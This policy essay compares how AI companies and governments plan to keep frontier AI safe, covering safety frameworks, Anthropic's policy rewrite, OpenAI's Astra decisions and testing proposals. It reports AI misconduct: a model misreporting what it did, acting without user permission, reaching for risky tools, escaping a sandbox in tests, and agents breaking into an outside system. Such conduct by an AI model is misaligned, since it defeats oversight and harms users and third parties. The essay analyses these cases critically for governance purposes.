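If AI keeps improving at the current rate, a tool that can do a day and a half of work when legislators start drafting a law would be able to do seven months of work by the time they finish. Growth on this scale has already happened once, since Anthropic's examples imply that the amount of work AI can do grew 180-fold in two years.

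ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible error in the human completion times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth figures depend only on the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

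A bigger uncertainty is whether the trend will last. Earlier in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends suggest. But growth could also be faster than the table shows, because the table uses a constant doubling time and leaves out any further acceleration from AI doing research. Some proposals would avoid this race between law and technology by having the law limit the speed of AI progress.

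### Which plans need time?

OpenAI's iterative deployment needs the most rounds of learning. If OpenAI released a model every four months, there would be 30 rounds in which to find failures and adapt if AI took ten years to go from human-level research to superintelligence, but only three if it took one year. Altman argues that an early start leaves less unused computing power, but this is of limited reassurance, because AI that does research could also get faster progress out of chips already in use. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, however, institutions would have longer to adjust to AI's effects on work, even if its capabilities rose quickly.

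A fast takeoff would leave little time for Anthropic's safety practices to spread to its rivals, which is one half of its theory. Its safety framework took about two years to become a legal duty for them, and OpenAI had adopted only part of its practice of embedding evaluators after two months. But a fast takeoff would strengthen the other half, the case for having a careful company in the lead, because whichever company was ahead when AI began speeding up its own development would make the most important decisions. If that company were Anthropic, it would have to use its lead to slow down, although METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's own models are already speeding up the race.

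Google DeepMind's plan would benefit greatly from a slow takeoff, because researchers could replace rough safety tests with methods they understand. A fast takeoff would make their results out of date unless AI sped up safety research just as much. Google DeepMind's researchers expected it to do so in the near term. The poor TASTE score is a reason to doubt this, because a safety team can run many more experiments and still struggle to tell which ones matter.

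If AI is distributed openly, the faster it improves, the more power a short lead gives. If the best open models are four months behind the best closed ones, and the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, the open models can do tasks a little under half as long. If it doubled every 1.8 months, the same lag would leave them with tasks about a fifth as long. A balance of power would then be hard to keep, even if everyone eventually got every model. A slow takeoff would let followers stay closer to the leaders and give defenders longer to repair their systems, but it would also give attackers longer to use each published model.

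Musk's plan needs the fewest rounds of testing and correction once AI has escaped human control, because nobody could correct its values after that. It needs many before then, because SpaceX has to find out whether training has made the AI curious and honest or only made it seem so. A slow takeoff would allow more of those tests and give people more time to look for ways to stay in control, though Musk thinks they will eventually lose control. In a fast takeoff, the values of the leading company's AI would probably matter most, and SpaceX is behind.

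## What would each company do if its plan were failing?

In a fast takeoff, a company would have little time to notice that its plan was failing, and even less to argue about what to do. Deciding in advance what counts as failure and how to respond would help. The closest the companies have come to publishing such decisions is their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and rivals later published their own.

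These frameworks address dangerous models but not failing plans, so a company could comply fully with its framework even if the assumptions behind its plan proved false. OpenAI's has no test of whether institutions are adapting fast enough to keep up with the company's releases. Anthropic's has no point at which the company would conclude that its rivals aren't following its example.

### What the frameworks require

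METR's comparison and a forum post, *All the lab's AI safety plans*, show how much the frameworks differed in 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* works quite differently from the other frameworks.

| Framework | Dangers covered | What the company must do | Who decides | Must it stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Carry out its planned safeguards and publish its reasoning about the risk | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Only in two situations, which both depend on rivals |
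| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Have safeguards before release at the High level, and during development at the Critical level | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, misalignment | Follow an approved response plan | Internal safety and compliance councils | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate |
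| Meta, 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Reduce the risk before release | Senior managers | Yes, if it can't reduce a critical risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Keep test scores within fixed limits | Staff responsible for each risk | No, but it may have to halt a release |

xAI's limits are the easiest to check, but a precise limit can still be a lax one. In August 2025 the company required its models to lie less than half the time on the MASK test. Grok 4.1, which lied 49% of the time when it reasoned at length, therefore passed.

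Most thresholds compare a model with a baseline. OpenAI asks how much more a model would help a novice make a known biological weapon than the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic compares a model with the best AI models of 2023. These baselines stay fixed as AI improves, whereas DeepSeek compares a model with the best ones available, so its threshold could shift over time. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Read literally, that means a dangerous model could fall below Meta's threshold once a rival had released a similar one.

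### Promises that depend on rivals

Even a fixed threshold doesn't help much if the company can change the safeguards it triggers. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

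Such clauses make sense for misuse because, as in DeepSeek's comparison, one company's refusals protect nobody if criminals can use a rival's model instead. The argument is much weaker for misalignment, because every misaligned model adds a separate chance of disaster. If two companies each run an independent 10% risk of losing control of a model, the combined risk is 19%, so the company that follows adds nearly as much risk as the one that started.

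These clauses can also lower everyone's standard without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose companies A, B and C each block 99% of dangerous requests. Outsiders can see the attacks that get through but not the monitoring, so each company underestimates its rivals' safeguards by two percentage points. B estimates that A blocks 97% and relaxes its standard to 98%. C estimates that B blocks 96% and moves to 97%. A estimates that C blocks 95% and moves to 96%. After nine such steps, the latest company to move blocks only 90%, so it lets through ten times as many dangerous requests as it did at the start. Each company announced its change, stayed above its estimate of the rival it cited, and judged correctly that one point made little difference.

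A fixed minimum of, say, 95% would stop the decline at that level. Accurate measurements by outside evaluators would prevent the decline entirely, since no company in this example started out careless.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

For more than two years, Anthropic's policy barred it from training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections. Anthropic had committed to pausing if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this version of the policy with what it called a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026).

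The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Keeping catastrophic risk reliably low now belongs to the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It still promises to delay a model in some cases, but only if the model can replace its researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. For such a model, the old and new texts compare like this:

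| If safeguards fall short and... | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close competitor is careless | Pause, with a possible exception | No duty to delay |
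| It can't tell what its competitors are doing | Pause | Use its best judgement |

The possible exception was a footnote from October 2024, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic now says its old commitments applied regardless of what other developers did, which makes them sound slightly stricter than they were.

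The biggest change is that Anthropic may now continue unless it has good evidence about its competitors, which is hard to get. Under the old policy, it had to stop unless it could show that its safeguards were good enough. In late 2026, several companies were close to the lead and there was no agreed way to compare their safeguards, so Anthropic probably had no firm duty to delay under the new policy.

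In return, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskiest ones it uses internally, and say whether the benefits justify the risks. If it finds that an internal model poses much greater risks than it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. At least 200 employees must see each report unredacted. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though it doesn't treat these goals as hard commitments.

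Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, must both explicitly approve any argument that relies heavily on what rivals are doing. If a model crosses the threshold for AI-accelerated research and Anthropic heavily redacts the report, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that one company can't control the total risk. If it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found lists of required controls too rigid, because it couldn't predict far in advance which tests or protections a future model would need.

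Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had read a draft. He told Time magazine that the change was understandable, but he worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Critics can add that a promise to stop is most valuable when rivals won't, because stopping then means falling behind. Anthropic dropped its promise before it had been tested in this way. Its defenders can reply that a pledge the company wouldn't have kept was worth little, and that admitting this is more honest. But if that's right, outsiders had been giving Anthropic credit since 2023 for a commitment it was never going to honour. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Every company has that freedom, and the old policy was valuable because it committed Anthropic to stopping in some circumstances instead of leaving the choice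 entirely to its judgement.

Anthropic has also revised its threshold for AI-accelerated research twice since February. Under the July version, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes. The company said that the threshold had been hard to define and was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That may well be true, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to rely on a threshold that it changes as its models approach it.

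### What OpenAI did about Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI staff concluded they couldn't rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

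Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. It announced stricter controls the next day and paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

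After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold until 28 August. It estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. In expert tests, Astra had broken out of a web browser's sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

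OpenAI still judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, with production safeguards off, Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. But Astra attacked in some of the British researchers' later exercises, so its perfect score on OpenAI's test did not reliably predict how it would behave in other tests.

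OpenAI set the threshold, designed the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient. The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had disbanded the team that does this work, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release. On 28 September its safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had fallen short of the company's alignment standards. *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (杨, 2026) reports, citing the Journal, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed on with tasks without the user's permission and tried to use outside tools even when this was risky.

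OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra just before its developer conference, where it usually presents new products. But according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had released three other new models that month, so it still had new products to sell.

At about the same time, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. This pause was separate from the one in the summer. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) connects it with a growing number of reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

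Nothing in the 2025 framework clearly required OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, because the framework doesn't track dishonesty or overstepping instructions. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's policy has no threshold. Anthropic's later delay in training its next model was also voluntary. These decisions are encouraging, since both companies gave up something their rules allowed them to keep. But outsiders can't predict such decisions or hold a company to them, and a company under more commercial pressure might decide differently.

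Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's pause in August. According to Axios, Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. Anthropic later found a gap in its monitoring of Mythos 5, which weakens this argument.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI is now rewriting its framework to cover training as well as release. On 28 September it published guidelines for using safety cases to do this. These are the structured arguments that Google DeepMind also hopes to rely on. Engineers in safety-critical industries used safety cases first, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also have to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

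A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run won't harm anyone outside the company". Developers break the claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. For a training run, they might argue that the model is unlikely to attack other systems, that the sandbox would hold if it tried, and that monitors would catch it quickly if it got out. A critic can then challenge a particular step. In an ordinary test report, developers can list dozens of good results without explaining why those results are enough to establish safety.

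卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI's guidelines are meant to work:

- Somebody from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, staff must immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run.
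- After a serious incident, OpenAI publishes its conclusions.

This comes closer than the older frameworks to specifying what counts as failure and what happens next. The automatic pause is especially useful because nobody needs the courage to order it. But OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice, and it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it couldn't yet make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

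Older industries have also learned that a safety case can be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe anyway. OpenAI's dissenting report is a good defence against such complacency, but the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, and no outsider has to approve the run.

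### Would a number help?

None of the eight developers that the Future of Life Institute reviewed in late 2025 had put a number on the risk that alignment or control would fail. In February 2026 Anthropic said its new risk reports quantify risk, but its policy requires only an overall assessment, not a number.

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. They can calculate whether a design meets that target because they know how often individual parts fail, but AI developers have no comparable data. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure, all in conditions that resemble the real danger. Nobody could safely give a superintelligence that many real chances to take over, and a model that recognises a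 test may behave better in it.

A company's estimate of its whole plan's chance of success would therefore be mostly opinion, and it would be hard to disprove. If Anthropic gave its plan a 90% chance of success and no disaster followed, the true chance might still have been 60%. A company could also understate the risk of failure to stay below a limit it had set itself.

Even so, an opinion of this kind would be worth publishing. If a company's leaders said there was a 10% chance of catastrophe, the public could object that this was too high, which it can't do when a company says only that it takes the risk seriously. A published limit would also make it harder for the company to accept slightly more risk with each model without admitting it.

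Estimates for smaller events would be even more useful, because outsiders could check them against what happens. Each company could publish the chance that one of its agents will break into an outside system in the next six months, or that its monitors will miss an act of sabotage planted by testers. If OpenAI had put the chance of a break-in at 1% in June 2026, outsiders would have known by the end of July how much to trust its other estimates.

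## What do the companies want governments and international bodies to do?

Companies can change the safety thresholds they set for themselves, so most of the plans give governments some part in keeping AI safe, though the parts differ widely. Hassabis and Amodei want outsiders to test models before release. OpenAI wants public money for defence, Zuckerberg and Huang want the state to keep the market open, and the Chinese government wants a new world organisation. Each request follows from the danger the speaker fears most, and nearly all would also help the speaker's business.

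### The state as tester

The US government already tests some models before release, under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024 with what is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to similar reviews, which cover cybersecurity, misuse and other risks to national security.

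In July 2026 Hassabis proposed something more permanent, a standards body resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that polices American stockbrokers, funded by the brokers and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power and rare skills, and SiliconANGLE reports that Hassabis would have the private sector supply most of both. A board of independent technical experts and open-source representatives would lead the work. According to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*, the body would cover American and foreign models, both open and closed. It would test them for dangerous capabilities and check whether users could get round their safeguards.

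At first, companies would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body running by the end of the year. The proposal was also company policy. Thomas (2026), who had suggested a FINRA for AI in April, notes that Google adopted the structure in June. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a similar body under the SEC. The SEC knows little about AI, but Fortune (2026) explains that it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator.

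A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA, which can fine or expel it. Until a law gives the AI body similar powers, it will be voluntary, and a company whose model fails the tests can release it anyway. Even with legal powers, a self-regulator can miss serious wrongdoing. In 2009 a review that FINRA commissioned found that its staff had missed chances over several years to investigate Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud, despite warnings.

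Amodei wants testing to be compulsory from the start. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft, which can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified them. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to undergo outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. To discourage officials from punishing companies they dislike, the law would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

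Until 2026, Amodei argued for lighter rules because he thought laws written too early would impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He now thinks those dangers are clear enough for binding rules. He also thinks the most powerful systems may eventually resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need even stricter controls.

The FAA is a good model for the powers the law should provide, but the 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on a company's own employees to check its products. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the aircraft's certification, then allowed it to keep flying after the first of two crashes, which together killed 346 people. AI testers could become just as dependent on the companies they test, especially if they are private firms competing for those companies' business.

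Both plans also focus on model releases, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing its models. A test in the last 30 days before launch would have come too late. Amodei's law would cover such cases only if it counted a company's own use of a model as deployment.

### The state as standard-setter

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy advised the US government in July, after Hassabis's proposal, on how to design its AI regulator. Two of the three had been senior AI officials in federal agencies. The White House chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

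Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

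The accord covers training, when the Hugging Face break-in happened, as well as release. It originally set no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then.

All of this remains voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that there is no set date for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. The auditors' quality is another weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may audit.

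| | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's testing law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | A government agency, or private testers it authorises | The company's own staff, then an auditor it hires |
| Who pays? | The leading AI companies | His essay leaves this open | The company |
| What is binding? | Nothing at first | Testing, security standards and incident reports | Nothing in law |
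| What if a model fails? | The company can still release it while the scheme is voluntary | The government can block or reverse the release | The company and its board decide what to do |

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it has no enforcement mechanism. Amodei and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as "mission accomplished", as Basu (2026) puts it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text allows for later laws, but Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked.

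The courts may enforce more than the accord does. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and that its agents' acting autonomously is no excuse. If the plaintiffs win, other companies will have a financial reason to contain their agents, regardless of what they promised the White House.

The European Union's AI Act already imposes legal duties on developers of powerful models and allows fines of up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. In summer 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Fourteen months later Zuckerberg signed the American accord, which created no legal duties.

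### The state as customer

OpenAI's proposals for the democratic governance of AI rely heavily on governments paying for stronger defences while the "defender's window" lasts. In November 2025 the company compared such defences to cybersecurity, which governments, companies and researchers built up over decades through encryption standards, monitoring and emergency response teams, rather than through a single law.

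The same document recommended little extra regulation for most of today's AI. If superintelligence arrived quickly, OpenAI thought ordinary regulation might not achieve much, and it wanted developers to work closely with governments and their safety institutes on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. Under this approach, companies and public institutes would share the testing, and taxpayers would pay for much of the defence. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI pushed harder for binding rules and called for compulsory safety documentation for large training runs. Under its own guidelines, though, OpenAI's staff decide whether a safety case has failed.

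A government that buys AI can demand safety in its contracts without passing a law. It and the seller also become dependent on each other. The companies have competed hard for this business. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their products for $1, and the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Long (2025) reports in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* that 24 technology companies attended the first meeting of the Genesis Mission, an effort to bring AI into the Department of Energy and other science agencies.

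In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon, one of its customers, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will give up government revenue for a principle. The dispute also shows why Amodei wants any law that lets officials block a model to include protections against political favouritism.

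### The state as protector of a national lead

Amodei's greatest fear is an authoritarian government with the strongest AI. He thinks a country even three years behind in AI could be like a medieval army facing the US Marines of the Second World War. He therefore also wants the United States and its allies to share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. In his policy essay he supports two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step.

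DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money, but the embargo on advanced chips. His statement is unusually credible evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers. Huang, by contrast, called the controls a failure in May 2025, because Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% and Chinese companies had put more effort into making their own chips. They could both be right, if the controls slow Chinese developers now and strengthen Chinese chipmakers later. In that case, a company that expects superintelligence within three years should care mostly about slowing the developers, while one that expects it in twenty years should worry more about strengthening the chipmakers.

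Nvidia has an obvious interest in the dispute. It took a $4.5 billion charge after the US government restricted its H20 chip in April 2025, and that December Trump allowed it to sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25% of the revenue. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since controls handicap its Chinese competitors. But its stated fear of Beijing is more believable because in September 2025 it also stopped selling to businesses under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, which one of its executives said would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

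The others have been less consistent. OpenAI supported export controls in its advice to the White House in March 2025, but that August Altman told reporters his instinct was that they wouldn't work, because China could build its own factories or find other ways round them. Google, which sells cloud computing abroad and designs its own chips, complained in 2025 that the rules then in force placed too heavy a burden on American cloud companies.

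### The state as guardian of open competition

Meta and Nvidia most want governments to avoid creating the gatekeepers that both companies fear. They want open-weight models to stay legal, and Zuckerberg also wants governments to protect a general right to learn from other models' outputs. Musk has asked the courts to intervene more directly. In August 2025, his companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that the two defendants' partnership shut rival chatbots out of the iPhone.

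Compulsory testing could harm competition even if nobody intended it to. If a full set of tests cost $20 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Amodei's computing threshold would exempt most small developers, and Hassabis's board would include open-source representatives. Neither measure would help a small company that wanted to train a frontier model, but such a company would already need billions of dollars for computing power.

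Amodei and Zuckerberg have quarrelled publicly, but both are concerned about concentrated power. Amodei worries that AI companies could come to behave like states, as the East India Company did, and thinks it is unsafe to entrust AI entirely to governments or entirely to companies. He proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Zuckerberg gives a very similar example, in which two sides each have a superintelligent lawyer. He expects this to result from distributing AI widely, while Amodei would make access a legal right.

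### The state as partner in a treaty

OpenAI once had the most ambitious international proposal of any company. In May 2023 Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. Under their proposal, once a project passed some threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority could inspect it, require audits, test whether it met safety standards and restrict its deployment.

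Enriching uranium takes large plants, and nuclear inspectors can measure how much each one has produced. AI inspectors would have a harder job, because a trained model is a file that somebody can copy in hours. They could instead count advanced chips, the closest equivalent to uranium, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. But even the IAEA can only report a country that refuses to cooperate. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb less than four years later.

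Current proposals are more modest. The body Hassabis proposes would be American-led, though he hopes it will set standards for the world. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies with compatible rules, in which every country keeps full authority over its own affairs. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology with developing countries. His plan emphasised access and common rules much more than inspections. China's best-known developers have largely left the subject to the state.

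The United States has opposed any world regulator. In February 2026, its delegation to a summit in India argued for "the rejection of global governance" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Other governments still favour joint statements. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), issued on 9 November, affirms a common responsibility to build AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available, aims that every company in this dispute could endorse.

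Washington has been more willing to deal with Beijing directly. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The two official texts it quotes match almost word for word, except that the American one replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, economic officials had already discussed early warnings of threats.

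A hotline helps only if the government answering it knows what happened. If a group of American AI agents broke into Chinese networks, the company would first have to tell the White House. When the president's AI task force began work in October, it told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If Congress passed Amodei's proposed testing law, prompt reporting would be compulsory and the hotline would work better.

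### Can a company want both export controls and cooperation with China?

Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while losing access to chips, which Chinese officials and state media treat as a contradiction. The Cold War suggests that the two can go together. From 1949, the United States and its allies used joint export controls to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. While those controls were in force, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1972 accepted the first limits on their long-range missiles.

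Export controls are easier to combine with some kinds of cooperation with China than with others. A channel for communicating about incidents benefits both countries whichever of them is ahead, and so does keeping biological weapons away from terrorists. An agreement to limit frontier training is much harder to combine with export controls, because China would be promising to stay behind. By contrast, the Soviet Union gave up little by agreeing to a missile freeze in 1972, because it had roughly as many long-range missiles as the United States.

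Amodei would start his coalition with democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards, giving them access to the chips. This would turn export controls into a bargaining tool. But members would also have to reject AI-powered repression, and the Chinese government is unlikely to give up surveillance it considers essential to its rule. His position would be more consistent if he separated the two conditions and said which chips China could buy in return for safety limits that inspectors could verify, even if its political system stayed the same.

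Export controls could also make such a deal easier to verify. Officials who enforce them need to know where advanced chips are, as would inspectors checking a limit on training, and smuggling hides chips from both. But American officials can't track the chips China makes for itself, so if controls speed up Chinese production, officials will gradually lose the information a treaty would need.

Huang's position has a similar problem. He argues that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but their dependence gives the US government influence only if it is willing to stop the sales.

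### What the companies lobby for

California's SB 1047 tested how much regulation the companies would accept in practice. The bill, which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have required large developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Musk supported it, and Anthropic asked for changes and then gave it lukewarm support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

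Its successor, SB 53, is much milder. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a frontier company earns in minutes or hours. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or a federal testing agreement, and welcomed the law after he signed it. Meta called it a positive step. Companies can also stay neutral in public while trade groups they fund oppose a bill. Two such groups, the Consumer Technology Association and the Google-backed Chamber of Progress, lobbied against SB 53.

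OpenAI also sent a subpoena to Encode, a small nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 53, as part of its legal fight with Musk. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called this intimidation. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was funding its critics, since Encode had supported his case against the company.

The larger fight is over federal pre-emption, in which Congress would override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Amodei had publicly called the ban too blunt. OpenAI and Google had both asked the White House that spring for federal rules that would override state rules on frontier AI. Huang said in December that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

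Political spending reflects the same positions. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants a single, light national framework for AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its founding donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law as a state legislator. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to the main fund supporting Trump. OpenAI said such donations were personal and that the company did not contribute to these funds. Meta had set aside about $65 million of its own money for state elections by February 2026, and said that inconsistent laws threatened American innovation.

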